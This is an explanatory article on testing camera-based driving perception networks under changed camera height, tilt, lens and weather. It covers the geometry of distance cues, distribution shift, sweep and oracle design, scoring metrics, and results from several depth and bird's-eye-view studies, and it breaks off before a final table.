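# Testing driving perception under changed camera height, distance and weather

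## How a camera judges distance and how a sweep tests it

Driving perception is the part of an automated or driver-assistance system that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. The description has to cover nearby objects, the distance to each and the road that is free to drive on, because the software that steers and brakes works from it. In camera-based systems, a neural network produces this description from images. Engineers train the network on images taken by a fleet of cars in whatever weather they encountered, and nearly all of the cars have the camera mounted in the same position.

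The network is then used under other conditions. *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird's Eye View Segmentation* (Klinghoffer, Philion and colleagues, 2023) lists several ways a camera's position can change: wear or damage shifts it, installation varies from car to car, or a manufacturer puts the same network into a different type of vehicle. Evaluators study the effects with a sweep, a test that changes one or more conditions in steps and records performance at each step. Knowing how a single camera estimates distance helps explain what a sweep measures.

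### Two cues for distance

Each pixel in a camera image records light from one direction, but does not directly record how far that light travelled. If every object in a scene were twice as large and twice as far away, the image would be the same. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *What the Averages Hide*, give the example of a photograph of a blank wall that could be one metre away or five. The lens adds more ambiguity, because a near object seen through a short focal length can look the same as a distant one seen through a long focal length.

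A network has to supply the missing scale from regularities in its training data. Even recent models that take the camera's properties into account still infer absolute depth largely from learned expectations, according to *DfD-GS* (2026), a paper that adds lens blur as a further clue. They do this well on average but occasionally make large errors. Jiang and colleagues ran 11 recent models, some of them both with and without lens data, on 4,406 photographs of everyday indoor and outdoor scenes. They counted an image as a failure when fewer than half of its pixels had a predicted depth within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. Even the best of the 18 resulting evaluations had a failure rate of 7.7%. Across all evaluations, 78.8% of failures had the shape of the scene right and only its overall scale wrong.

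Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, list eight cues from research on human vision that can give scale in an image, including converging lines, the fineness of texture and the bluish haze over very distant objects. They expected only two of the eight to matter much in KITTI, a widely used set of images recorded from a car. Its resolution is too low for texture and blur to help, and the distances are too short for haze.

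One of the two is apparent size:

Z = fH/h

Here Z is the distance to the object, f the focal length in pixels, H the object's real height and h its height in the image, also in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 m tall and 30 m away spans 50 pixels. A van 2.5 m tall and 50 m away also spans 50 pixels, so a system that misclassifies the van as a car will place it 20 m too near. The formula works only when the system has the object's true height.

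The other cue is the height in the image of the point where the object meets the road:

Z = fY/y

Y is the camera height, the vertical distance from the road surface to the camera, and y is the number of pixels between the horizon and the contact point. The formula doesn't depend on what the object is, so it works for a fallen crate as well as for a car. It requires a flat road and a known camera height and tilt. *CHARM3R* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives a general version that includes the camera's rotation and reduces to the expression above for a level camera. When the camera has rolled about its viewing axis, the distance depends on the contact point's horizontal position in the image as well as its vertical position.

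Raising the camera hardly changes an object's apparent size, but it moves the object's contact point in the image. How much a higher camera harms a network therefore depends on which cue the network relies on. The network that van Dijk and de Croon examined relied mainly on the contact point.

### A raised camera and a tilted one

In the image from a camera 1.5 m above the road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 30 m ahead touches the road 1,000 × 1.5 / 30 = 50 pixels below the horizon. If the camera is raised by 0.76 m, to 2.26 m, the contact point drops to about 75 pixels below the horizon. Software still set for 1.5 m then computes 1,000 × 1.5 / 75 and returns about 20 m instead of 30 m. The 0.76 m rise is the largest that Kumar and colleagues tested, and it takes a car's camera to about the height of a truck's.

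In general, changing the camera height by ΔH moves the contact point by fΔH/Z pixels, so the shift is larger for near objects than for distant ones. The calculated distance is still wrong by the same proportion everywhere, in this case about a third too short, because a given pixel shift changes the result more when the contact point is close to the horizon.

Each degree of pitch, the camera's rotation up or down, moves the whole image by about 17 pixels (1,000 times the tangent of one degree), whatever the distance. This shift has a modest effect on the distance cue for near objects but overwhelms it for far ones. The table compares the two changes for software that still assumes a level camera at 1.5 m.

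| True distance | Contact point below horizon | Shift when the camera rises to 2.26 m | Distance then computed | Shift when the camera tilts 1° down | Distance then computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 100 px | 51 px down | 10 m | about 17 px up | 18 m |
| 30 m | 50 px | 25 px down | 20 m | about 17 px up | 46 m |
| 60 m | 25 px | 13 px down | 40 m | about 17 px up | 199 m |
| 90 m | 17 px | 8 px down | 60 m | about 17 px up | none: the point lies above the assumed horizon |

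One degree of pitch is ordinary. *Automatic Dynamic Headlamp Leveling utilizing Camera-based Vehicle Pitch Detection* (Lottner, Reiter and Herrmann, 2025), by engineers at Ford, reports that heavy luggage or acceleration can tip a typical passenger car nose-up by as much as 1.5°, and hard braking can tip it nose-down by up to 1°. At 30 m, a fully loaded boot therefore moves the contact point by 26 pixels, about as much as raising the camera to truck height. Braking is more worrying because it makes the car ahead seem farther away than it is. Even an uneven road is enough to cause errors, since *Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2021) shows that slight changes in the vehicle's pose make single-camera detection less accurate.

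Yaw, rotation to the left or right, leaves the contact point at the same height but shifts the object's estimated position sideways by about half a metre per degree at 30 m.

Even a correctly placed camera measures distance less precisely as objects get farther away. In the example, misplacing the contact point by one pixel produces an error of 0.6 m at 30 m and more than 5 m at 90 m, because the error grows with the square of the distance. Stein, Mano and Shashua worked out limits of this kind in *Vision-based ACC with a single camera* for a cruise control system that uses one camera to keep its distance from the car ahead.

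Software can correct for camera pitch by finding the true horizon in each image and measuring y from there. It can also estimate camera height from lane markings. If a lane of real width W spans w pixels at a row y pixels below the horizon, the camera height is Wy/w. *Real time vehicle distance estimation using single view geometry* (2020) describes a system that recovers its camera height from a known lane width and the horizon. Any error in the assumed lane width carries over to the height and to every distance. Software that takes a 3 m lane to be 3.5 m wide will overstate them all by 17%.

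### Rain, low sun and darkness

Weather and light can degrade the image without changing this geometry. Drops on the windscreen bend light and smear parts of the image. Spray hides where the tyres of the vehicle ahead meet the road, and a wet road reflects that vehicle's lights, adding bright shapes below the true contact point. Fog reduces contrast more as distance increases. Light from a low sun saturates the pixels around the sun, erasing detail there, and scatters across the rest of the image. At night, the sensor collects so little light that short exposures are grainy and long ones are blurred.

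Darkness also hides the horizon. Lottner and colleagues instead track features across frames and find the point from which the features appear to spread as the car moves forward. Their system averages over many images taken only while the car is driving steadily. This works for aiming headlamps, but it does not capture the sudden dip of an emergency stop.

### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines it as any difference in the joint distribution P(x, y) between training and use, where x is the input and y is the correct answer (here a distance, no longer a number of pixels). When P(x) changes but P(y|x), the distribution of answers for a given input, stays the same, machine-learning researchers call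 this covariate shift. They call a change in P(y|x) concept shift.

Light rain mostly changes the inputs. A car 30 m away still touches the road 50 pixels below the horizon, but the image now has streaks. Raising the camera changes the relation between the image and the correct distance. A contact point 75 pixels below the horizon corresponded to 20 m throughout training and now corresponds to 30 m. If the model also receives the camera height Y as an input, the relation is stable again, because Z = fY/y holds for every Y. The inputs still change, because they now include a height that was not in the training data.

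Supplying the number does not guarantee that the model uses it. Klinghoffer and colleagues trained a network called Cross View Transformers, which takes the camera's extrinsics (its position and rotation on the vehicle) as input. These values never varied in the simulated training data, and the trained network ignored them.

The two kinds of shift are also harder to separate than their definitions suggest. An image with no visible car means an empty road in clear weather but is very weak evidence of one in thick fog, so the fog changes both the inputs and their relation to what is on the road. A raised camera in heavy fog is a case in which both change at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention such cases but set them aside as rarer than the others and, at the time, impossible to solve.

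*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) identifies a further problem with inputs that could never have occurred in training, such as a view over the roofs of cars for a model trained only at car height. P(y|x) has no fixed value for these inputs in the training distribution, so the usual measure of concept shift can take any value. Chen and Xia fix the definition by pairing test inputs with nearby training inputs and comparing the answers across each pair, so the result depends on what counts as near. The looser term "out-of-distribution input", an input unlike those in the training data, also means little until the evaluator states the criterion, for instance a camera more than 10 cm higher than any in the training set.

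Manufacturers set a separate boundary, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, including limits on weather, place and time of day. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes this definition from SAE J3016, a standard vocabulary for driving automation. Safety guidance from the University of York adds that the vehicle must detect when those conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, for example by handing control back to the driver. Neither the definition nor the guidance refers to training data. A sweep is most useful for testing conditions that are inside the system's design domain but outside anything its network was trained on, as rain at night can be.

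### Building a sweep

Klinghoffer and colleagues started from one front-facing camera, placed as in the public driving dataset nuScenes. They varied its pitch from −20° to 20° in steps of 4°, its yaw over the same range, and its height from zero to 30 inches (0.76 m) above the starting point in steps of 3 inches. Changing one factor at a time takes 31 placements, including the original. A full grid would take 1,331 (11 × 11 × 11), each with its own set of images. But a one-factor sweep cannot show how factors combine. Height and pitch probably do, because raising a camera moves the contact point down in the image and tilting it downward moves the point up, so the two errors partly cancel. As a compromise, the team added five placements that changed height and pitch together, for a total of 36.

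Each step in a sweep needs a unit. Metres and degrees have an obvious meaning on a real vehicle, but weather is often graded more loosely. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, tested 33 models under a range of camera corruptions at three levels of severity. Levels like these allow a fair comparison between models, but nobody can match them to a particular storm unless they are linked to millimetres of rain per hour or metres of visibility.

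An evaluator should keep everything they are not varying fixed, ideally down to the same cars on the same street. Real traffic never repeats itself, and Klinghoffer and colleagues found no public road dataset with large differences in camera position, so they rendered their images in CARLA, a driving simulator. Even there, the weather varied at random from scene to scene, according to the supplement to *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird's Eye View Segmentation*. The score for each camera height is therefore an average over weather and cannot show whether raising the camera does more harm in rain.

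Simulation provides this control, but rendered images may differ from real ones in ways that affect the network. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the rules for fully automated driving a UN forum adopted in June 2026 require manufacturers to show safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and to use virtual tools that meet strict credibility criteria.

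A model may score lower at a new camera placement because the placement is unfamiliar or because the task is harder from there. To separate the two causes, evaluators train a source model on one placement and test it on all the others. For each changed placement, they also train and test an oracle model on that placement alone. Suppose the source model scores 50 at its original height and 30 at a new height, where the oracle scores 45. Of the 20 points lost, 15 are then due to unfamiliarity and five to the harder view.

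The oracle's score is a reference point, not a strict upper limit. Both Klinghoffer and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues found oracles that scored higher at some changed heights than at the original one. A higher camera sees over more obstacles, which might explain part of this, but Kumar and colleagues also found higher scores below car height, which it can't explain. Neither team established the cause, so the gap between source and oracle at a given height includes an unidentified effect.

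### Scores for maps, boxes and distances

Many driving networks produce a bird's-eye-view segmentation, an overhead map of vehicles and road made from camera images. Evaluators score it by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover together. The same measure works for 3D boxes, with volume in place of area. If a network gets the size and direction of a 4 m car right but puts it 1 m too far away, the predicted and true lengths overlap for 3 m out of a combined 5 m, so the IoU is 0.6.

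For detectors that draw such boxes, the usual score is AP3D, the average precision of 3D detection. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and AP3D averages it over levels of recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. A box counts as correct only if its IoU is above a set threshold. Kumar and colleagues use thresholds of 70% and 50%, so the car placed 1 m too far away would fail the first and pass the second. With all else perfect, a box for a 4 m car can be off by about 0.7 m in distance and still pass the 70% threshold. AP3D does not measure how far off a box is once it fails the threshold, so a car 30 m away counts as the same miss whether the network places it at 20 m or 28 m.

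Two further measures are calculated directly from distance. Mean depth error is the average signed difference between predicted and true distance, negative when the network places objects too near. Absolute relative error is the average size of the error as a percentage of the true distance. In the example of the raised camera, the errors are about −10 m and 34%. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the signed measure, so a network that places half the cars 5 m too near and the rest 5 m too far has a mean depth error of zero. Absolute relative error avoids this cancellation but doesn't show the direction of the errors. As Jiang and colleagues point out, unsigned scores cannot distinguish a constant bias, which one correction factor would remove, from a scale that varies between images. Both measures also exclude any car the network missed. Kumar and colleagues, for instance, compute mean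 depth error only over boxes that closely match a real car in the image.

Averages can hide rare, severe errors. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, the model MoGe-3 had almost the same mean accuracy on KITTI as on ETH3D, a set of indoor and outdoor scenes, but it failed on 0.3% of KITTI images and 5.5% of ETH3D images.

### Open and closed loop

These scores come mostly from open-loop tests, in which the model's output does not affect the images it receives next. The evaluator feeds the model recorded or rendered images and compares its output with the correct answers. In a closed-loop test, the output steers or brakes a real or simulated vehicle, so it affects the next image.

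Errors that look similar in an open-loop test can have very different consequences in a closed-loop test. A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and braking at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop. Suppose the car starts braking as soon as the computed gap to a stationary obstacle falls to 30 m. If the camera is at 2.26 m and the software is set for 1.5 m, the true gap at that point is 45 m, and the car stops with 20 m to spare. If the two heights are swapped, the true gap is only 20 m, and the car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. An open-loop test would record absolute relative errors of 34% and 51%, while a closed-loop test would record an early stop and a crash.

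Closed-loop results also depend on the starting distance, the gap between the test vehicle and the obstacle when a run begins. At 20 m/s, a run that starts 20 m from the obstacle ends in a collision however good the perception is. Starting at 200 m gives the system several more seconds of images to correct an early mistake.

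## Depth estimation when the camera is tilted or moved

Van Dijk and de Croon altered a depth network's input images and recorded how its estimates changed, to find out whether it judges distance by an object's size or by its vertical position in the image. They mainly tested MonoDepth, a network published in 2017 that learns from stereo image pairs and then estimates distance from a single image. In an ordinary photograph, a more distant car is both smaller and closer to the horizon. To separate the two cues, they cut cars out of KITTI images and pasted them onto empty road in other KITTI images. In one set they shrank the car but left its contact point with the road in place. In another they moved the contact point but kept the size, and in a control set they changed both. Each set ran from the car's original distance to three times that distance.

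MonoDepth did well on the control set. When only the position changed, its estimates still followed the intended distance but were slightly too long and more scattered. Changing only the size did not affect the estimates at all. MonoDepth gave the same distance as before for a car shrunk to a third of its size with its tyres at the same point in the image. The estimates of three other networks, trained by different methods, also did not respond to the change in size.

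A pasted car has no true distance, so the test can only measure relative changes. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a newer version of the experiment that avoids this limitation by rendering scenes and setting depth, size and vertical position independently.

### How much of a tilt MonoDepth registered

To use the contact point, a network needs the camera's pitch. It could treat the pitch as fixed, which is nearly true in KITTI, or estimate it from each image. To test which MonoDepth does, van Dijk and de Croon fitted a line to the road in its depth map and extended it to infinite distance, which gives the horizon implied by the network's depth estimates. They compared this with the true horizon, measured by lidar (a laser scanner), as the KITTI car rocked on its suspension. The regression coefficient was 0.60, where 0 would mean that MonoDepth treats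 the pitch as fixed and 1 would mean that it follows the tilt fully.

That figure may be too low, because the horizon moved by only about 10 pixels either way and noise in the lidar measurement would pull the coefficient towards zero. Van Dijk and de Croon therefore simulated larger tilts by cropping each image up to 30 pixels above or below its centre, equivalent to two or three degrees of pitch. The size of this shift is known exactly, and they report a coefficient of 0.71 in an earlier version of the paper. The other three networks also detected only part of the shift, and all four underestimated roll.

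Even a partial correction helps a good deal. In the earlier example, a one-degree downward tilt shifted the image by 17 pixels, and software that ignored the tilt placed a car 30 m away at 46 m. If a network accounts for 71% of the shift, 5 pixels remain, and it places the car at 33 m. It places a car 60 m away at 75 m instead of 199 m. The network still makes cars seem farther away than they are, which is the dangerous direction, and the error still grows with distance.

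To use the contact point, the network must also find it. When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog into road images, MonoDepth's depth map showed flat road in their place until a dark shadow was added underneath. In a test with simple shapes, a black lower edge at least 13 pixels thick brought the estimated distance to within 10% of the estimate for a realistic object. A white edge did not have this effect, although its contrast with the road was about as strong.

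Van Dijk and de Croon could not say whether this behaviour came from the uniform camera position in the training images or from the convolutional design that all four networks shared. A later blog post, *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, repeats the tests on DPT, a transformer network. DPT made some use of apparent size, followed changes in pitch better than MonoDepth and detected the fridge without a shadow. But DPT was also trained on a larger and more varied set of images, so the comparison doesn't show whether the architecture or the training images made the difference.

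### Ten dashcam placements on one van

Cropping can imitate a small tilt, but it cannot change the camera's height. For *A New Dataset for Monocular Depth Estimation Under Viewpoint Shifts*, Pjetri, Caprasecca and colleagues (2024) moved a real camera. They fixed two identical dashcams to the windscreen of a cargo van in Alpharetta, Georgia. The base camera stayed near the rear-view mirror, 1.78 m above the road. They moved the other about once a week, through ten placements, and released three ten-minute videos for each. All the driving was on suburban roads in daylight, without bad weather. Because both cameras recorded the same drive, a difficult scene raises the error of both, so the difference between their errors is a fair estimate of the placement's effect.

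The van had no lidar, so to get true distances the team marked points on the painted bays of an empty car park and computed a homography. This maps image pixels to positions on a flat ground plane. An object detector then drew a box around each road user, and the homography converted the midpoint of the box's bottom edge into a distance.

They checked this approach on KITTI, which has lidar. MonoViT, the depth network they were testing, had an average error of 16.8% measured against the mapping and 13.6% against lidar. Distances from the mapping and lidar had a rank correlation of 0.97. This agreement is close enough to detect a change in error of ten points or more, but not of one or two. Rank correlation is also lenient, because a mapping that overstated every distance by 20% would still score 1. The KITTI mapping came from the dataset's published camera calibration, whereas the van's came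 from points matched by hand for each camera placement. The check therefore supports the assumption of a flat road but provides little evidence about the accuracy of the hand calibration.

### Why one scaling factor

MonoViT learns from video without distance labels, so its output is correct only up to an unknown multiplier. Evaluators usually calculate that multiplier separately for each image, by dividing the median true distance by the median predicted distance. Suppose a tilted camera makes a network place cars at 5, 10 and 20 m when they are really at 10, 20 and 40 m. This scaling doubles every prediction and reduces the error to zero, but a vehicle on the road has no true distances with which to make that correction.

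Pjetri and colleagues computed one scale factor from separate base-camera footage and applied it to every placement, so any change in scale caused by moving the camera counted as error. The table gives the absolute relative error at all ten placements. "Added" is the moved camera's error minus the base camera's on the same drives, in percentage points.

| Placement | Vertical offset | Pitch | Other rotation | Base camera | Moved camera | Added | Added after fine-tuning |
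|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 cm | −4° | none | 18.3% | 19.4% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | −10° | none | 19.4% | 29.0% | 9.6 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 16° | none | 17.2% | 26.1% | 8.8 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 0 | −4° | roll 2.5° | 18.5% | 21.4% | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0 | −4° | roll 5° | 20.9% | 21.3% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 16° | roll 5° | 20.5% | 40.4% | 19.9 | 16.2 |
| 6 | −5 cm | 5° | yaw −5° | 19.6% | 24.0% | 4.4 | 1.6 |
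| 7 | −5 cm | 16° | yaw −5° | 19.0% | 47.5% | 28.5 | 26.4 |
| 8 | 30 cm | 5° | yaw −5° | 18.5% | 23.6% | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 30 cm | 16° | yaw −5° | 19.2% | 25.9% | 6.6 | 2.5 |

Placements 1 to 5 were also 5 cm to one side of the base camera, and placements 6 to 9 were 65 cm to the left. The paper labels the rotations inconsistently, with yaw before roll in its list of placements and roll before yaw in its results, although the numbers are in the same order in both. The table here uses the labels from the results because they match Pjetri and colleagues' explanation that the curve of the windscreen turned the camera sideways at the four left-hand placements.

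Moving the camera 30 cm vertically alone added only 1.1 points of error, which is within the uncertainty of the method. Modest pitch also did little harm. The base camera was pitched at −4° during the drives for placement 0 and at 6° for the rest, and its error stayed between 17% and 21%. Software that assumed a level camera would have been useless at 6°, so MonoViT must have estimated much of the tilt from the image. Its error rose to 29.0% at −10° and 26.1% at 16°, and the worst results came from combining 16° of pitch with roll or yaw.

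Most of that error came from a change of scale. When Pjetri and colleagues computed a separate scaling factor for each camera and placement, the factor was 6,133 for placement 7 and 3,310 for the base camera. For objects at the same true distance, MonoViT's estimates from placement 7 were typically 46% shorter than from the base camera, which is close to its total error of 47.5%. Scaling each image separately would have hidden most of this failure. At placement 1, estimates were instead about 26% longer than from the base camera.

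Pjetri and colleagues take this link between pitch and scale as confirmation that the network relies on vertical position, but the errors seem to go in the wrong direction. If image rows are counted from the top, as is usual, a positive angle in their pitch formula means a downward tilt. That tilt should make a network that relies on the contact point place cars too far away, but at 16° MonoViT placed them too near. Either the formula's sign is reversed or something other than the contact point caused the change.

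Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of images, barely helped at the worst placement, where the error fell from 47.5% to 44.1% and the part added by moving the camera fell from 28.5 to 26.4 points. At placements 1, 2 and 9, the added error fell by about half or more. All the fine-tuning footage came from the base camera at −4°, so the network could learn about Georgia's roads and the dashcam's lens from it, but not about a steep tilt. The team also used very small learning rates, 10⁻⁸ or below, so training may have changed the network very little. The result shows that this fine-tuning was not enough, but not whether footage from tilted cameras would have helped more.

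### Height and pitch together

Placements 7 and 9 had the same pitch (16°), yaw and sideways position and differed only by 35 cm in height, yet moving the camera added 28.5 points of error at one and 6.6 at the other. Placements 6 and 8 also differed by 35 cm in height, but at their pitch of 5° the added errors were almost equal, at 4.4 and 5.1 points. Increasing the pitch from 5° to 16° therefore added 24 points of error at one height and less than two at the other.

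This looks like an interaction, in which the effect of one change depends on the value of another. Varying one factor at a time would have missed it, because the 28.5 points could not be predicted from the 1.1 for height alone (placement 0) or the 8.8 for pitch alone (placement 2).

However, the evidence for an interaction is weak. The team recorded the placements in different weeks and on different roads, with only one set of drives for each. Unusually hard scenes probably don't explain the result, because the base camera's error was between 18.5% and 19.6% in all four cases. An error in the hand calibration at placement 7 is harder to rule out, since it would produce the same pattern. Simple geometry doesn't explain the gap. Changes in height and pitch can partly cancel, but with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a car 15 m away, a 35 cm change in height moves the point where the car meets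 the road by 23 pixels, while an 11° change in pitch moves it by about 190. Confirming the effect would require repeating the four placements on the same route, with lidar on the van.

### Robustness to weather and robustness to tilt

Pjetri and colleagues chose MonoViT because it had achieved state-of-the-art results in the RoboDepth challenge, which tests depth networks on images with simulated bad weather, poor light and sensor damage. They thought this made it promising for changes of viewpoint too, but its error more than doubled at the worst camera placement.

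Simulated snow or sensor noise changes only the image, so a depth network does well if its output stays the same. Tilting the camera changes the relation between image and distance, so the network has to change its output by the right amount. Success on the first kind of test is therefore no evidence of success on the second, and calling a depth network "robust" is misleading without saying which change it is robust to.

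Pjetri and colleagues tested only one network, so they could not tell whether networks that do well in simulated weather are better or worse than others under tilt. In *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared nine newer models under changes to both lighting and camera. They rendered 38 scenes containing chairs, desks, cabinets, fish or cacti and altered one thing at a time, producing 13,693 variations. They measured each model's average error and its instability, meaning how much the error varied between versions of a scene. Instability averaged 0.18 when they changed the lighting, 0.35 when they panned or tilted the camera, 0.42 when they rolled it and 0.55 when they changed the focal length while moving the camera to keep the object the same size. The most accurate model was not always the most stable.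 Depth Pro had the lowest error under roll, but its instability was 0.50, compared with 0.32 for UniDepthV2.

### Tests of newer models

Nugent and colleagues could not have detected the failure that Pjetri and colleagues found, because they fitted each prediction to the object's true depth before scoring, which removes errors of overall scale. Their pan and tilt results therefore concern only the predicted shape. The average error was 1.72, the same as under changed lighting. Such fitting can remove most failures, as Jiang and colleagues found when an ideal correction of scale eliminated 98.3% of those in their everyday scenes.

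Drone researchers have tested metric distance estimates without such fitting and under larger changes of viewpoint. In *AerialMetric*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) flew a drone over four sites at two heights (80 m and 120 m), with four pitch angles from 45° below the horizon to straight down and two fields of view. Unlike the dashcam study, they covered all 16 combinations at each site. The table compares average errors on KITTI with those on the drone images. Every model received the true lens data.

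| Model | KITTI | Drone images, range over four sites |
|---|---|---|
| UniDepthV2 | 5.6% | 11–21% |
| MoGe-2 | 8.6% | 12–62% |
| Metric3D v2 | 5.3% | 64–81% |
| Depth Anything 3 | 7.3% | 87–94% |
| MoGe-2 after fine-tuning on aerial images | 8.1% | 11–18% |

Errors near 100% mean that a model placed distant ground almost at the lens. In one example, Depth Pro estimated about 2 m for points 185 m and 219 m away. Accuracy fell sharply between 80 m and 120 m, and it varied irregularly with pitch, so an evaluator could not have predicted the results at one angle from those at the next. *DAPM* (2026), another drone study, compares three models across pitch, height, roll and field of view and finds that pitch had the largest effect on accuracy for all three.

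A car's camera never looks straight down from 80 m, and part of the failure probably came from the unfamiliar distances rather than the angle. The fine-tuning result applies more widely. Song and colleagues trained MoGe-2 on aerial images from many heights and angles, plus a small share of ground-level images. This corrected most of the failure without reducing the model's accuracy on KITTI. The dashcam team's fine-tuning footage lacked this variety.

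The closest evidence from roads comes from *GVDepth* (Koledić, Petrović and colleagues, 2024), which trained networks on KITTI and tested them on four driving datasets recorded by other cars, each with its own camera setup. The baseline predicted distance directly, and a second version corrected for focal length. A third predicted where the point on the ground directly below each object would appear in the image, then converted that position to a distance using the known focal length, camera height and pitch.

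| Test data | Baseline | Corrected for focal length | Corrected for focal length, height and pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (same cameras as in training) | 6.0% | 5.8% | 5.7% |
| DDAD | 16.1% | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| DrivingStereo | 25.6% | 12.0% | 10.4% |
| Waymo | 31.6% | 19.1% | 13.4% |
| Argoverse | 46.3% | 10.5% | 14.7% |

The scenery and lens changed along with the camera's position, so the baseline's loss of accuracy can't be attributed to height or pitch alone. On Argoverse, correcting for focal length removed most of the error, which suggests that the lens was the main cause. Waymo's cameras sit much higher, so its results are more informative about the effect of camera position. Correcting for focal length left an error of 19.1% on Waymo, and adding height and pitch reduced it to 13.4%.

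The lens remains a problem for newer models. *Zoom In, Scale Out* (2026) shows that current metric depth models treat digital zoom as if the camera had moved closer. Jiang and colleagues found that supplying the true lens data cut the failure rate of MoGe-3 from 23.8% to 7.7%, but those data do not include the camera's height or pitch.

Networks newer than those of 2019 therefore still have this weakness, at least for viewpoints far from the training data. Its size for a car is less certain, because none of these 2025 and 2026 tests moves a windscreen camera by a few tens of centimetres or a few degrees and scores the distances without rescaling. DPT's results, and MonoViT's steady error between −4° and 6°, suggest that small tilts would affect newer models less than they affected MonoDepth.

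Koledić and colleagues built the geometry into the network, so their method needs an accurate camera pitch. They had to recalibrate the height and pitch for the datasets because some of the published values were missing or wrong. A single calibration also cannot account for the car tipping by a degree when it brakes.

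## Overhead maps from 36 camera placements

A depth network estimates a distance for each pixel, but the software that plans a car's path usually works from an overhead map. Klinghoffer and colleagues measured how such maps degrade when the camera is mounted in a different position. Later benchmarks have kept the core of their design, which compares a source model with oracle models.

*Towards Viewpoint Robustness for Bird's Eye View Segmentation* (2023) uses 25,000 CARLA images for training and 5,000 for testing at each of 36 camera placements. The networks had to mark the area of ground that vehicles occupy. In the data release, the training images come from one simulated town and the test images from another, so a network could not score well by memorising streets. The team trained every model three times and reported the mean and spread of its scores, so readers can compare a drop in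 IoU with the random variation between runs.

Five of the placements change height and pitch together, always adding 6 inches (15 cm) of height for each extra 4° of downward tilt. For a car 30 m away, the tilt moves the contact point about 14 times as far as the rise does. These five placements therefore mostly repeat the downward half of the pitch sweep and provide little evidence of how height and pitch interact.

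### Two ways to build the map

The team tested two networks that use the camera's position in different ways. Philion and Fidler (2020), in *Lift, Splat, Shoot*, introduced the one that relies on explicit geometry. It works in four steps:

1. For each pixel, the network predicts a feature vector c (a list of numbers describing what is there) and a probability α for each candidate distance. The candidates are 1 m apart, from 4 m to 45 m.
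2. It places a copy of the feature at every candidate distance along the pixel's line of sight, scaled by the probability of that distance, so the copy at distance d is α_d × c. If the network is confident, nearly all of the feature lands at one point. If not, the feature spreads along the line.
3. The camera's extrinsics and lens data convert these points to positions around the car. The network then divides the ground into 0.5 m squares and adds up all the features in the vertical column through each square.
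4. A second network takes the resulting grid, 200 squares by 200, and marks the vehicles.

"Shoot" refers to a path-planning step that the viewpoint tests did not use.

Cross View Transformers, which Zhou and Krähenbühl (2022), in *Cross-view Transformers for real-time Map-view Semantic Segmentation*, introduced, never estimates a distance explicitly. It first extracts a feature φ for each patch of the image. From the lens data and the camera's rotation, it calculates the direction of that patch and converts the direction to a learned code δ. Each cell of a coarse 25 × 25 map has a learned code c of its own, and the camera's position has a code τ. The network then scores how well each patch matches each cell:

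similarity = (δ + φ) · (c − τ) / (|δ + φ| |c − τ|)

Each cell takes an average of the image features, weighted towards the patches that match it best. The network repeats this with finer image features and enlarges the result to 200 × 200 cells. It has to learn during training which directions correspond to which cells, because no step calculates this.

### Where the scores fell

Small changes in pitch, yaw or height sharply reduced the IoU of both networks, except that height affected Lift-Splat-Shoot much less than pitch or yaw did. Klinghoffer and colleagues give the example of a 10° downward tilt that lowers the IoU of Cross View Transformers by 17%, which probably means 17 percentage points, since they write other differences in IoU the same way. In a later experiment with the same tilt, IoU fell from 17.0% to 1.4%.

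The paper attributes Lift-Splat-Shoot's tolerance of changes in camera height to its vertical columns. A feature placed half a metre too high or too low still falls in the same column, so the error disappears when the network sums the column, a step that Cross View Transformers lacks.

This can only be part of the explanation, because a feature at the wrong distance lands in the wrong column. A raised camera should cause that error in a network that judges distance by the contact point. Kumar and colleagues, who extended the dataset to lower cameras, identify depth estimation as the main cause of lost accuracy at new heights. The height changes were also milder than the pitch changes. For a car 30 m away, the largest increase in height moves the contact point about as far as 1.5° of tilt, less than half the smallest pitch step. But the architecture must also matter, since Cross View Transformers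 lost more accuracy from the same height changes.

When the yaw differed between training and testing, Lift-Splat-Shoot's maps came out rotated by that difference. At 30 m, a 4° rotation moves a vehicle sideways by 2.1 m, more than the width of a typical car. A network could therefore find every car and still score close to zero. Rotating the map back corrects this, but pitch and height have no equally simple correction.

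### An input that never varied

Cross View Transformers did not use its extrinsics in the CARLA sweep because they had been constant during training. Training changes a network only in ways that reduce its error on the training images, and learning how the map should change with the extrinsics would not have reduced that error. The model's performance therefore dropped in the sweep entirely because the images were unfamiliar.

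Zhou and Krähenbühl's original tests had already shown signs of this problem. They replaced the calculated directions with one learned code per camera, which contained no calibration data. IoU on nuScenes fell only from 36.0% to 34.4%, whereas it fell to 31.0% when they removed the codes. They suggest that calibration hardly varied in the dataset, so the network could learn the geometry as a fixed code.

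In a second experiment, Klinghoffer and colleagues trained the network on 30,000 real images from 43 recording sessions. Real calibration varies slightly, and this time the network learned to use the extrinsics. The team tested it on images from DRIVE Sim, a more realistic simulator made by NVIDIA, with the camera in its original placement and in six others. The table gives IoU in per cent.

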